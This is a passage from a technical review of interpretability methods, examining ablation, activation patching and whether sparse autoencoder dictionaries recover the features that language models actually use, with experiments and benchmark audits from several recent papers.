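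Their method for finding backups compares the effect of deleting each head in the intact model with the effect once the main heads are gone, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. It identified the known backups with a score of 0.941, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665. When other sets of three heads that did similar damage were deleted instead, the score was only about 0.40, so the backups respond to the loss of these particular heads. When Gong and colleagues deleted the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the correct name's lead fell sharply.

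*Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a vision model. It compares deleting a block with same-sized disturbances unrelated to what the block computed, and finds that compensation depends on the block's content.

Researchers dispute whether backup components switch on after a deletion. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) that the components that seem to compensate were already opposing the deleted one. Suppose the output is *a* + *b*, where *a* contributes *x* and *b* = −*a*/2. Deleting *a* also removes the opposing contribution from *b*, so the output falls by only *x*/2.

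To tell the two accounts apart, they changed a signal in steps instead of deleting it. They gave four language models true and false statements and found one or two neurons in each that carried just over half of the models' preference for the right verdict. They then set those neurons to values between the one for the original statement (λ = 1) and the one for its opposite (λ = −1), and measured how much each later component *r* supported the verdict:

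*E*ᵣ(λ) = *own*ᵣ + γᵣλ

Here *own*ᵣ is the support that doesn't depend on the changed neurons, and γᵣ is how strongly the component follows them. A backup component should stay flat until the signal is weak enough to switch it on and then rise, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should follow a straight line with a negative slope.

Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines they fitted to three settings also predicted two others fairly well. This is good evidence for standing opposition in that task, though they had selected components that write words related to truth or falsity. In the name task, seven of the ten heads they could test fitted the pattern, so some heads may work differently.

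If a component has a true backup, deleting the component can hide the network's reliance on it. If it has a counterweight instead, the deletion correctly measures the component's net effect and understates only its direct contribution. In either case, a small effect from a single ablation is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the component.

### Activations outside the normal range

Interventions can create activations that no input would produce. Suppose a network's normal activations fill a disc of radius *r* centred at the origin. If a researcher combines the first coordinate of (*r*, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, *r*), the result is (*r*, *r*), which is outside the disc, about 1.41*r* from its centre. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves that something like this must eventually happen for almost any shape. It also found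 abnormal activations in practice with three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and distributed alignment search.

The paper's example of a harmful case is a network that sorts inputs into classes A and B. One hidden unit computes ReLU(*h*₁ + *h*₂ − *h*₃ − *h*₄) and is zero on every normal input. To turn a B into an A, the researcher adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to the activation (0, 0, 1, 0), which gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The two units that normally indicate A stay at zero, but the normally inactive unit rises to 0.5, so the network outputs A as expected through a mechanism it never uses on normal inputs.

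An abnormal activation may also produce the expected output in the researcher's tests and an unexpected one elsewhere. In the paper's version of this network with an added context signal, the same edit produces A at some signal strengths and an unrelated class, C, at others.

Distance from normal activations doesn't settle which interventions to trust. In Makelov and colleagues' small network, all normal activations have the form (*t*, 0, *t*). The suspect patch produces (3, 2, 1), about 2.4 away from the nearest normal activation, while the accepted patch of the third unit produces (1, 0, 5), about 2.8 away. Both patches give the same value of 2*h*₂ + *h*₃ as the normal activation (5, 0, 5), so all three produce the same output.

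Whether an abnormal activation matters therefore depends on the claim being tested. Both patches are harmless if the claim is that the output follows 2*h*₂ + *h*₃. The suspect patch is misleading if the claim is that *x* normally travels through the second unit, because that unit is never 2 in a normal run. *Addressing divergent representations* makes the same point in general terms but offers no reliable way to tell which cases are harmful.

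When learning the alignment map, researchers can reduce the problem by penalising the distance between each patched activation and the average of normal activations that have the intended values. In a language model, a small penalty brought patched activations closer to normal ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In synthetic tasks, maps that kept patched activations closer to normal ones also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

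### What would make a claim of use credible

The claim that GPT-2 uses a direction in its residual stream to track name order is well supported. Makelov and colleagues found that patching this direction flipped 74.8 per cent of answers on sentences with new names, objects and templates. They also found that the heads in layers 7 and 8 already known to signal name order write to it. About 91 per cent of its length lies in the space that the name mover heads read from, compared with about half for a random direction. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most affects which name those heads attend to is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for a random direction.

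This evidence is much stronger than the flipped answers alone, because a dormant pathway would not normally have a known source that writes the signal and a known component that reads it. Patching the residual stream also strengthens the evidence, because everything that earlier layers send forward at that token position passes through it, leaving no route around the patch. It is unclear why patching this single direction had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation. Perhaps other parts of the activation oppose the signal, or the search may have relied slightly on the same effect as in the MLP.

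Testing a new property first requires inputs on which it varies independently of other properties that could explain the result, including the answer the model is about to give. A probe on those inputs can identify which property is represented, as it did for the arithmetic subspace. The intervention should then switch the property to another value it actually takes instead of deleting it. This should be done on inputs not used in the search, while probes check that other properties stay the same.

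The result also needs a baseline. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) compares its learned subspace with random ones and with a simpler splice of activations, and counts only the effect beyond theirs. It also tests whether the subspace transfers to other types of input, and whether separate subspaces control what a model reports and how it reasons. If the patch beats such baselines, researchers should compare it with a patch of the whole component and remove any part that can't affect later layers. If the direction's effect holds up under both checks, and researchers can identify which parts of the network produce the direction and which use it, it is probably part of the route the network normally takes.

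If the output doesn't change, the claim that the network ignores the property needs just as much support. The researcher has to show that the intervention changed the property, and repeat it with possible backup components deleted or held at their normal values. Few published claims, positive or negative, come with all of these tests, and running them all may be impossible for a property spread over many layers.

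## Do learned dictionaries find the properties that a network uses?

Such tests take a lot of work even for one direction, and a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can produce more than 100,000 directions for a single layer. Researchers therefore usually judge a whole dictionary by summary scores. They take good scores as evidence that its latents are features in the theoretical sense, meaning properties that the network represents and uses. Several studies have shown that a dictionary can score well even when most of its latents are not features in this sense.

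### Predicting, steering and mediating

In a survey of 138 SAE studies, Lamsiyah and colleagues separate three claims about a latent. It may predict something, such as whether a review is positive. It may steer the model, so that switching it on makes the model write more favourably. Or it may mediate the model's decision, meaning that the model normally uses the state the latent describes to judge the review.

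To test whether a latent predicts a property, researchers compare its accuracy on new texts with that of a probe trained on the original activations with the same labels. To test whether it can steer the model, they compare it with a simpler method, such as adding the average difference between two groups of activations, and check what else changes in the output. SAE latents often do worse in both comparisons. In one benchmark that Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss, researchers tried to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference scored 84.5 when applied to the activations and 42.3 when applied to SAE latents, although the two versions used different layers.

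A poor result in these comparisons doesn't rule out mediation, because the network may rely on a state that is neither the best classifier nor the best control. A good result doesn't establish mediation either, because a latent can affect the output through a normally idle unit, as in the misleading patch that Makelov and colleagues described.

Lamsiyah and colleagues give an example in which the output is *h*₂ + *h*₃ and the hidden values are (2, 0, 1) on input A and (0, 0, 0) on input B. In normal runs, the whole difference between the outputs comes from the third unit. A latent along (1, 1, 0)/√2 doesn't include that unit, but three tests still suggest that the network uses it. The latent is active only on A, so it predicts which input the network received. Copying its value from A to B raises B's output from 0 to 1, so it can steer the output. Removing its contribution from A leaves (1,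 −1, 1) and lowers the output from 1 to 0.

### Recovering features that are known in advance

With synthetic data, researchers can check a dictionary against the features they put in. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them at varying strengths. They then trained SAEs with the same numbers, 3,200 latents of which about 20 could be active at once, although nobody could set these numbers correctly for a real model.

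They compared TopK, JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. TopK keeps exactly 20 latents for every activation, while BatchTopK keeps an average of 20 per activation over a batch. Matryoshka SAEs contain nested dictionaries, so the first few latents have to reconstruct the activation without the rest.

In the more realistic version of the test, the most common features occurred in about one activation in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four architectures explained 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 100 is perfect. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the true features, compared with 7 to 9 per cent for the other three.

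This is partly because a few common features account for most of the variance. With these frequencies, the most common 8 per cent of features account for about 55 per cent of all occurrences. An SAE that learns only these can reconstruct about half of the variance accurately and approximate some of the rest with mixtures. TopK's result also looks better than 43 per cent suggests, because the most common 43 per cent of features account for nearly 99 per cent of occurrences, though this is little help in finding a rare property.

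Frequency can't be the whole explanation. When Korznikov and colleagues made every feature equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of the features, but the other three recovered almost none, even though they still explained about 67 per cent of the variance. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true directions had a latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

The reason is probably that 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. Among that many random directions, the closest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 with it. That direction alone removes about 12 per cent of the squared error (0.35² ≈ 0.12), even though it is unrelated to how the activation was made. If each of 20 latents removed 12 per cent of the remaining error, less than a tenth would be left. An SAE's encoder does worse than this because it has to choose all its latents at once, but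 a large dictionary can still reconstruct activations fairly well without the right directions.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on the number of active latents, but that success may depend on setting the limit correctly. In a different synthetic experiment with 128 features, Lamsiyah and colleagues found that TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of the features when it kept 20 latents active and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50.

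### A larger test with correlated features

Korznikov and colleagues expect real networks to be harder than their synthetic data, in which the features occur independently. But their data are unusually hard in another way, because each direction typically has a neighbour with a cosine similarity of about 0.36. With the same ratio of directions to dimensions, random directions in the 2,304-dimensional activations of the language model Gemma-2-2B would have nearest neighbours with a similarity of only about 0.09.

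In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) chose a value in between. Their data have 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.15 between nearest neighbours. They estimate that a billion features would overlap this much in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. Many features are correlated, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies. For example, a feature like "golden retriever" can occur only when "dog" does, and never together with another breed.

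Every activation is a weighted sum of fixed directions, so the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. This matters because people often excuse an SAE's failures on language models by saying the models may not represent everything linearly.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treated each latent as a detector for the true feature it matched best. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the latent detects most occurrences of the feature with few false alarms. The best architecture, Matryoshka, peaked at about 0.88, while supervised probes on the same activations averaged 0.974 for the 4,096 most common features. When more latents could be active at once, they detected more occurrences but also produced more false alarms.

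A score of 0.88 is much better than recovering 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although it measures only how well each latent detects its best match. Some of the shortfall comes from the test's design. The SAEs had 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that a language model has more features than any dictionary trained on it has latents. An SAE that is too small can lower its error by mixing several features in one latent. They regard this mixing as the problem that better architectures should solve, but the test doesn't show how well an SAE of the right size would do.

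In the same test, matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction of the five architectures, but their latents matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time, always taking the one that best fits the part of the activation not yet reconstructed. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, the reconstruction of these SAEs improved and the match got worse. A more thorough search apparently finds more ways to build an activation from directions that only overlap with the true ones.

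It is less clear which architecture is best. Korznikov and colleagues also trained their four architectures on the SynthSAEBench data, with their own settings. TopK matched the true features best, with an average cosine similarity of 0.64 or 0.83 depending on how many latents could be active. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 or 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK, but they found Matryoshka better than BatchTopK and JumpReLU, both of which beat it in Korznikov and colleagues' test. The details of training must matter a great deal, so one laboratory's good result with an architecture is weak evidence that the architecture recovers features in general.

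### Partly random dictionaries on real models

Language models have no ground-truth features to compare with, so Korznikov and colleagues asked how well a dictionary can score when it is prevented from learning properly. They trained ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B alongside three restricted versions. In the frozen-decoder version, each latent keeps its random starting direction, and only the encoder learns when to use it. In the frozen-encoder version, random weights determine which inputs activate a latent, and training adjusts only the latent's threshold and direction. The soft-frozen version lets each direction change as long as its cosine similarity with the random starting direction stays at least 0.8.

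The table gives the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, of which about 160 are active at once. "Probing" is the accuracy of a classifier that sees only the most informative latent for a concept, such as the language of a text; chance is 0.5. "Editing" tests whether swapping latents between "Paris" and "Tokyo" can change the country the model gives for Paris to Japan while the language it gives stays French. The editing score is the average of how often the intended attribute changes and how often the others stay the same.

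| Dictionary | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Interpretability scores were also close. One language model labelled each latent, and another used the label to predict which of 100 passages would activate the latent. The second model was right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained dictionary and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30 per cent of latents scored above 70 per cent.

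A score is good evidence that training found the model's features only if a dictionary that couldn't find them would score much lower. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that a dictionary can score well on probing just because it is large, since among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with any given concept by chance.

Still, Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong. No single baseline performs about as well as full training on every measure, and the headline comparison uses the best baseline for each. Across all the models and layers they tested, full training was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons for explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

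The soft-frozen baseline, which does best overall, is also less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a soft-frozen latent can learn a great deal about a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that such a latent has practically no chance of reaching a given feature's direction, but their calculation covers only exact matches. Their stricter version is more convincing because the dictionary still scored 0.64 for probing and 0.68 for editing with the limit at 0.95, where a latent can turn much less.

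Some of the ties in editing mean even less. One frozen-decoder dictionary for Llama 3 8B explained none of the variance, and its latents classified at chance. Yet it scored 0.485 for editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0.5, because it leaves all the other attributes intact. In a later layer of Gemma, every dictionary, trained or not, scored between 0.49 and 0.51. The trained dictionaries barely supported editing in these layers, so a random dictionary could match their scores without supporting it either.

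### A network that has learned nothing

As a different control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs normally on transformers whose weights were still at their random initial values (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, these SAEs had interpretability and reconstruction scores similar to those of SAEs for trained transformers.

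A random transformer has learned nothing, so its latents can't describe anything it learned to compute. But its activation at each position still depends on the word there, and an SAE can pick up the differences between words. A latent that responds to one word is easy to label, and the label will predict its activity very well. High scores can therefore reflect structure in the text that would survive almost any processing.

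The result shows that good labels for most latents in a dictionary are not enough to conclude that the dictionary describes what the network has learned. That conclusion also requires a baseline score from a random network of the same design. The result doesn't show that SAEs find the same things in trained and random networks. A latent for a single word and a latent for sarcasm could have equally accurate labels, and an average score would hide the difference.

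### Whether the benchmarks measure what they should

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, the standard collection of tests for SAEs. A sound measure should rank SAEs by how well they recover true features. To check whether SAEBench's measures do this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on the SynthSAEBench data and added an artificial "oracle", which has the true directions and gives their exact strengths.

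Spurious correlation removal, one of the measures in SAEBench, failed badly. Researchers train a deliberately biased probe, for example on data in which every doctor is a man, then measure how much of the bias disappears when they delete the latents most associated with gender. At the usual setting of ten deleted latents, the perfect oracle scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents deleted, the score's correlation with true recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score worse.

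Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents that matter most to one probe and checks whether probes for related classes still work. At its usual setting, it had no correlation with true recovery (−0.03). Chanin tracked SAEs for Gemma-2-2B during training and found that, with 500 latents deleted, both measures fell over time, as though an untrained SAE were better.

Probing with a few latents was more reliable. For features that the SAE had room to learn, the probing score's correlation with true recovery was 0.70 with one latent and 0.76 with four. With 16 latents, however, almost every SAE classified more than 99 per cent of examples correctly, even though the average match between latents and true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing with 16 latents therefore can't be used to distinguish a good SAE from a mediocre one. A newer version, which uses 113 datasets instead of 5, was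 the most reliable measure in the audit.

Even reliable measures can fail to detect small differences between SAEs. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE with three random seeds each, and only 7 of 34 measures distinguished the variants with confidence. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several other measures, a different variant scored best for each seed.

Chanin could not check automated interpretability or the editing test against known answers, because synthetic activations come without text or a language model. Those two tests are among the four measures on which Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random dictionaries, and a third, reconstruction, is known to be misleading. Chanin's audit also depends on how closely the synthetic data, which Chanin helped design, resemble real activations.

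The audit changes how the random baselines should be interpreted. If a measure can't detect good dictionaries, two dictionaries can tie on it even when one is much better. The baselines therefore remove a reason to believe that trained latents are features, but they give little reason to believe that they aren't. Korznikov and colleagues make the same point, and present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a verdict on SAEs.

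### Labels that don't fit

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examines individual latents, repeating earlier work by Anthropic with public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and labels written by another language model. Some latents match their labels. One in layer 18, labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms", responds to "coffee" and "espresso", and to coffee terms in German and Japanese. Amplifying it after "My favorite drink is" made Llama write about coffee instead of margaritas.

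The latent in the title is a different one, in layer 29, labelled "references to coffee". It responds to the token "coff", which also begins "coffin". The prompt "He told me that, at the funeral, five people lowered the" normally leads the model to write "coffin", but when this latent was suppressed, the model used words like "casket" instead. A latent labelled as being about Morocco also responds to "mor" in "morsel" and "morals". Another, labelled as being about exposure to hazards or influential experiences, also responds to photographic exposure. One labelled as being about climate change is active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

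The usual scoring method would probably not reveal that the label "references to coffee" is wrong. In Korznikov and colleagues' procedure, half of the 100 test passages activate the latent and the other half are random. Coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so most of the activating passages would mention it. Hardly any of the random passages would contain either word, so the label would score very well. Only passages chosen because they nearly fit, such as one about a funeral, would reveal the mistake.

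A wrong label doesn't mean that the latent corresponds to nothing. Containing the token "coff" is a perfectly good input property, and a network that reads and writes tokens has reasons to represent it. In the terms used earlier, the researchers may have found a real vehicle and misdescribed its content. Since layer 29 is close to the output and suppressing the latent changed the word but not the topic, the latent may even concern the word that the model is about to write. The paper objects that the purpose of SAEs was to find human concepts and not strings of letters. That is a serious problem for anyone who relies on the labels to monitor a model, but it is not evidence that the latent fails to match something the network uses. The climate change latent is harder to defend, because a property that is present on nearly every token distinguishes almost nothing. (Perhaps only its strength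 is informative.)

Labels are also too coarse to tell latents apart. Three latents in different layers have the same label, "references to coffee", yet they respond to different parts of the same text and have different effects when amplified. Layer 18 has five latents with labels about coffee. The experimenters wrote ten words or phrases to fit each label, and only two of the five latents responded more strongly than the others to the ones written for them.

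The paper doesn't estimate how common such errors are, because its authors chose the examples by hand. They also describe latents for regret, "would have" and lists, all of which have activity and effects that fit their labels. They argue that even a few easily found failures are a concern if people want to use the method where safety depends on it, and the examples are enough to support that argument.

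### What defenders can reply

It is still an open question whether TopK recovers features in a language model. It recovered them nearly perfectly in the simpler synthetic test, which supports the view that SAEs find features. Korznikov and colleagues answer that this advantage doesn't carry over to real models, because partly random versions of TopK again scored close to the trained one on Gemma-2-2B. But they also argue that these measures can't certify whether a dictionary has found the right features, so the similar scores can't show that TopK failed to find them.

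A more general defence of SAEs is that synthetic data may not resemble real activations, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso admit. Nobody knows how many features a language model has, how strongly they correlate or how much their directions overlap, and there may be kinds of structure that nobody has thought to include. Real activations may be less crowded than those in the test by Korznikov and colleagues, which would help SAEs, or they may contain features that aren't single directions, which would hurt them. This defence weakens the claim that SAEs must fail on real models, but it provides no evidence that they succeed. That evidence is needed because SAEs make mistakes even when all their assumptions hold.

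A dictionary doesn't have to be entirely right to be useful, because researchers can treat its latents as candidates and test them one at a time. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite work by Marks and colleagues on sparse feature circuits, which trace how a model makes verbs agree with their subjects. The nodes of these circuits are latents, plus extra nodes for whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, and the researchers intervene on them to test their effects. The extra nodes show how much the model's handling of agreement depends on something the dictionary missed. Lamsiyah and colleagues count the results as evidence that the latents have a role in the model's mechanism, at least for the sentences tested.

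On this reply, a latent no longer counts as a feature simply because an SAE has learned it. A successful edit isn't enough either, since partly random dictionaries can also produce one. A researcher who picks the most promising of 70,000 latents has to confirm it on new inputs, because the best of so many will look good partly by luck. To support a claim of mediation, the latent must also vary with the property when nobody intervenes, and later parts of the network must respond to that variation. The "plural subject" latent in Pythia-70M would pass a steering test but fail this one, because its activation doesn't track whether the subject is singular or plural.

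## Is there one correct list of features?

Even if every latent in a dictionary passed those tests, a second dictionary for the same activations might contain different latents that also pass. It would then be unclear which latents are the network's features. This couldn't happen if each network had one correct list and every good method found it.

Many researchers have hoped for one correct list of features. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete (it includes every necessary feature) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). Elhage and colleagues wanted to identify and enumerate all the features in a model, partly for safety. With a full list, researchers might be able to check that a model will never lie. A partial list wouldn't be enough, because the feature for lying could be missing from it. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders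 Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, point out that this plan seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition of the network.

If a model built the meaning of "king" from basic features such as "masculine", "royal" and "leader", that would challenge holism, the view in the philosophy of language that words get their meanings from their relations to one another. Grindrod (2026) defends holism against this challenge in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*.

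Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition". They take the pluralist view that researchers should judge a list of features by how well it serves their purpose. Similarly, biologists describe the same mechanism at several levels, and the level that matters most depends on what they want to explain.

### What larger dictionaries add

Bricken and colleagues noticed that latents split as dictionaries grow. One dictionary had a single latent for base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A larger one had three, for base64 letters, base64 digits and base64-encoded ASCII text. If splitting were the only change, dictionaries of different sizes would represent the same concepts at different levels of detail.

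Leask and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small, using eight dictionaries with between 768 and 98,304 latents. Their method, stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the reconstruction error. When a latent's direction has a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller dictionary, adding it usually reduces the error, so it carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. When the similarity is higher, adding the latent tends to increase the error because the combined dictionary contains the same information twice, so the latent has to replace its counterparts instead.

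In the dictionary with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest dictionary, which has 768. For example, one of the 657 activates on the phrase "make sure", and its closest matches in the smallest dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. On text where this latent is active, the smallest dictionary's error is 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the error of the dictionary that contains it is 0.29 higher.

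The smaller dictionaries are therefore incomplete. A larger one could be complete, but the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. Larger dictionaries also have a different problem, in that some of their latents resemble several latents in a smaller dictionary, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a meta-SAE, an ordinary sparse autoencoder that learns to reconstruct the 49,152 directions of another dictionary instead of a network's activations. It has 2,304 latents and uses about four of them for each direction. It decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into scientists, Germany, famous people, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system decomposed into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

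This is good evidence that many latents overlap with more general ones, but weaker evidence that they are only combinations of them. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. The unexplained part of the Einstein direction might be what distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists. In another test, a language model was given the labels of a latent's parts and had to pick that latent out of five. It was right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent by chance. However, the four wrong options were random latents, so recognising the general topic would often have been enough.

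The method also examines only directions, not how later layers use them. If a later neuron responded to Einstein but not to Max Planck, the network would be using "Einstein" as a unit, even if the "Einstein" direction were exactly a sum of other directions.

Small dictionaries miss information and large ones often combine separate pieces of it, so no single size is likely to give the canonical list. Leask and colleagues advise choosing the size that suits the task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments can't settle the question, because they covered only two models and none of the very largest dictionaries, and because a method can fail to find a list that exists.

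### What changes with the random seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, and a canonical list of features shouldn't depend on them. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs from different random weights, each with 32,768 latents, on the same MLP in Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one to make the pairs as similar as possible, once by encoder row and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

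Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Even with nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents are easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted well when it was active. The latent matched to it in the other dictionary, with a similarity of about 0.10, responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. A single training run therefore misses latents that researchers would want to find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

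Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, compared 96 SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents. For every latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other SAEs, but few were close to that average. About 52 per cent were stable (reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the other SAEs), and about 10 per cent were unstable (reappearing in at most 5 per cent).

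These figures don't contradict the lower ones from Paulo and Belrose, who used larger dictionaries and also required the encoder rows to match. The type of SAE matters too, as some of Gerasimov and colleagues' results show:

| Type of SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
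| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |

The ReLU SAE is the most reproducible but has the worst reconstruction. Its stability does not prove that its latents are correct, because a training method can produce the same error every time. In the coloured shapes example, the sparsity penalty favours latents for combinations whatever the seed.

Allowing more latents to be active at once makes dictionaries less reproducible. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), about 64 per cent of latents were stable with 64 active, 56 per cent with 128, and almost none with 256. More training reduces the share of unstable latents only up to a point. In Gerasimov and colleagues' main setting, that share levelled off at about 8 per cent after 10 billion tokens.

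Researchers may be able to find out which latents to distrust from a single run instead of dozens. *Neighbor Crowding* predicts a latent's stability from six statistics of one run, with a score of 0.869, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predicting from only how often the latent is active gives a score of 0.610.

Stable latents also matter more to the model's predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues deleted random sets of stable latents and sets of unstable latents. The unstable sets were four times as large because unstable latents are active less often (on 0.18 per cent of tokens, compared with 0.44 per cent). Deleting the stable latents still did much more damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's prediction of the next token. The labels also differ. The word "substring" appears in the labels of 39 per cent of unstable latents and 11 per cent of stable ones, while "phrase" appears in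 the labels of 4 per cent of unstable latents and 32 per cent of stable ones.

Dismissing the unstable latents on this evidence would be risky, because a property that matters once in 100,000 tokens hardly affects the average prediction but could be what a safety researcher is looking for.

Two dictionaries can also perform about equally well without having the same latents. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data instead of the seed, comparing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5, 25 or 50 million activations with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. A BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million activations came fairly close to the reference in preserving the model's predictions, but only 2 per cent of its latents matched latents in the reference by Paulo and Belrose's criterion. The share rose to 29 per cent with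 50 million activations. Several other standard scores barely depended on the amount of data, or rose and fell without a clear trend.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that dictionaries trained on different amounts of data become identical, apart from the order of their latents, as the data grow. The proof assumes that training finds the best solution and that all the best solutions contain the same latents. The second assumption is close to the point in dispute, so the theorem gives conditions for a unique list but doesn't show that one exists.

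### Features with several dimensions

Some instability may come from looking for single directions where the network uses a larger space. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a feature as a function that maps each input in some set to a point in a space of one or more dimensions. The paper calls a feature reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, it separates into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. The latitude and longitude of places would be an example of the first kind, and dog breeds would be an example of the second.

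A point that can be anywhere on a unit circle is irreducible. Its two coordinates aren't independent, since the vertical coordinate must be 0 when the horizontal one is 1. Most points also have two nonzero coordinates, however you rotate the axes.

Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar directions and examined what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, one group placed the days of the week on a circle in calendar order, and another did the same for the months. They tested whether models use the circles with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral got 31 of 49 prompts right and Llama 3 8B got 29. GPT-2 got only 8, about as many as it would by guessing among the seven days, so it has the circle but apparently can't use it for this task.

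For Mistral and Llama, researchers moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with average values. In early layers, this changed the models' preferred answer almost as much as patching the whole layer. When they tried positions inside and outside the circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle.

A plane has no built-in axes, so an SAE has to learn some. Take the point (0.6, 0.8) on a circle of radius 1. On axes rotated by 45 degrees, its coordinates are (0.99, 0.14), and either pair of numbers reconstructs the point exactly. If the data fill the circle evenly, the average sparsity penalty is also the same for both pairs of axes. The loss then favours neither pair, so which one the SAE learns can depend on the random seed.

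A single plane isn't quite enough to explain the measured instability, though. An SAE's strengths can't be negative, so it needs four latents to cover two axes in both directions. If a second set of four is rotated by any angle, each of its latents is still within 45 degrees of one in the first set, so its cosine similarity to that latent is at least 0.71, just above the usual threshold of 0.7. In three dimensions, a latent can point along the diagonal between the other dictionary's axes, where its highest similarity is 1/√3 ≈ 0.58, and in ten dimensions this can fall to 0.32. The explanation works better for larger spaces, or for latents that mix a plane with directions outside it.

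Gerasimov and colleagues created the problem on purpose. They built synthetic activations in 32 dimensions from 100 directions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those for the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. (By the argument above, tidy sets of axes would have matched, so these latents probably covered the plane unevenly or mixed in other directions.)

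This experiment had a correct list of features because the experimenters wrote it, but the SAEs still produced different lists. The experimenters could partly recover the 20 directions by grouping examples on which only one unstable latent was active. Latents can therefore be unstable even when there is a definite set of features, because the method may fail to find it.

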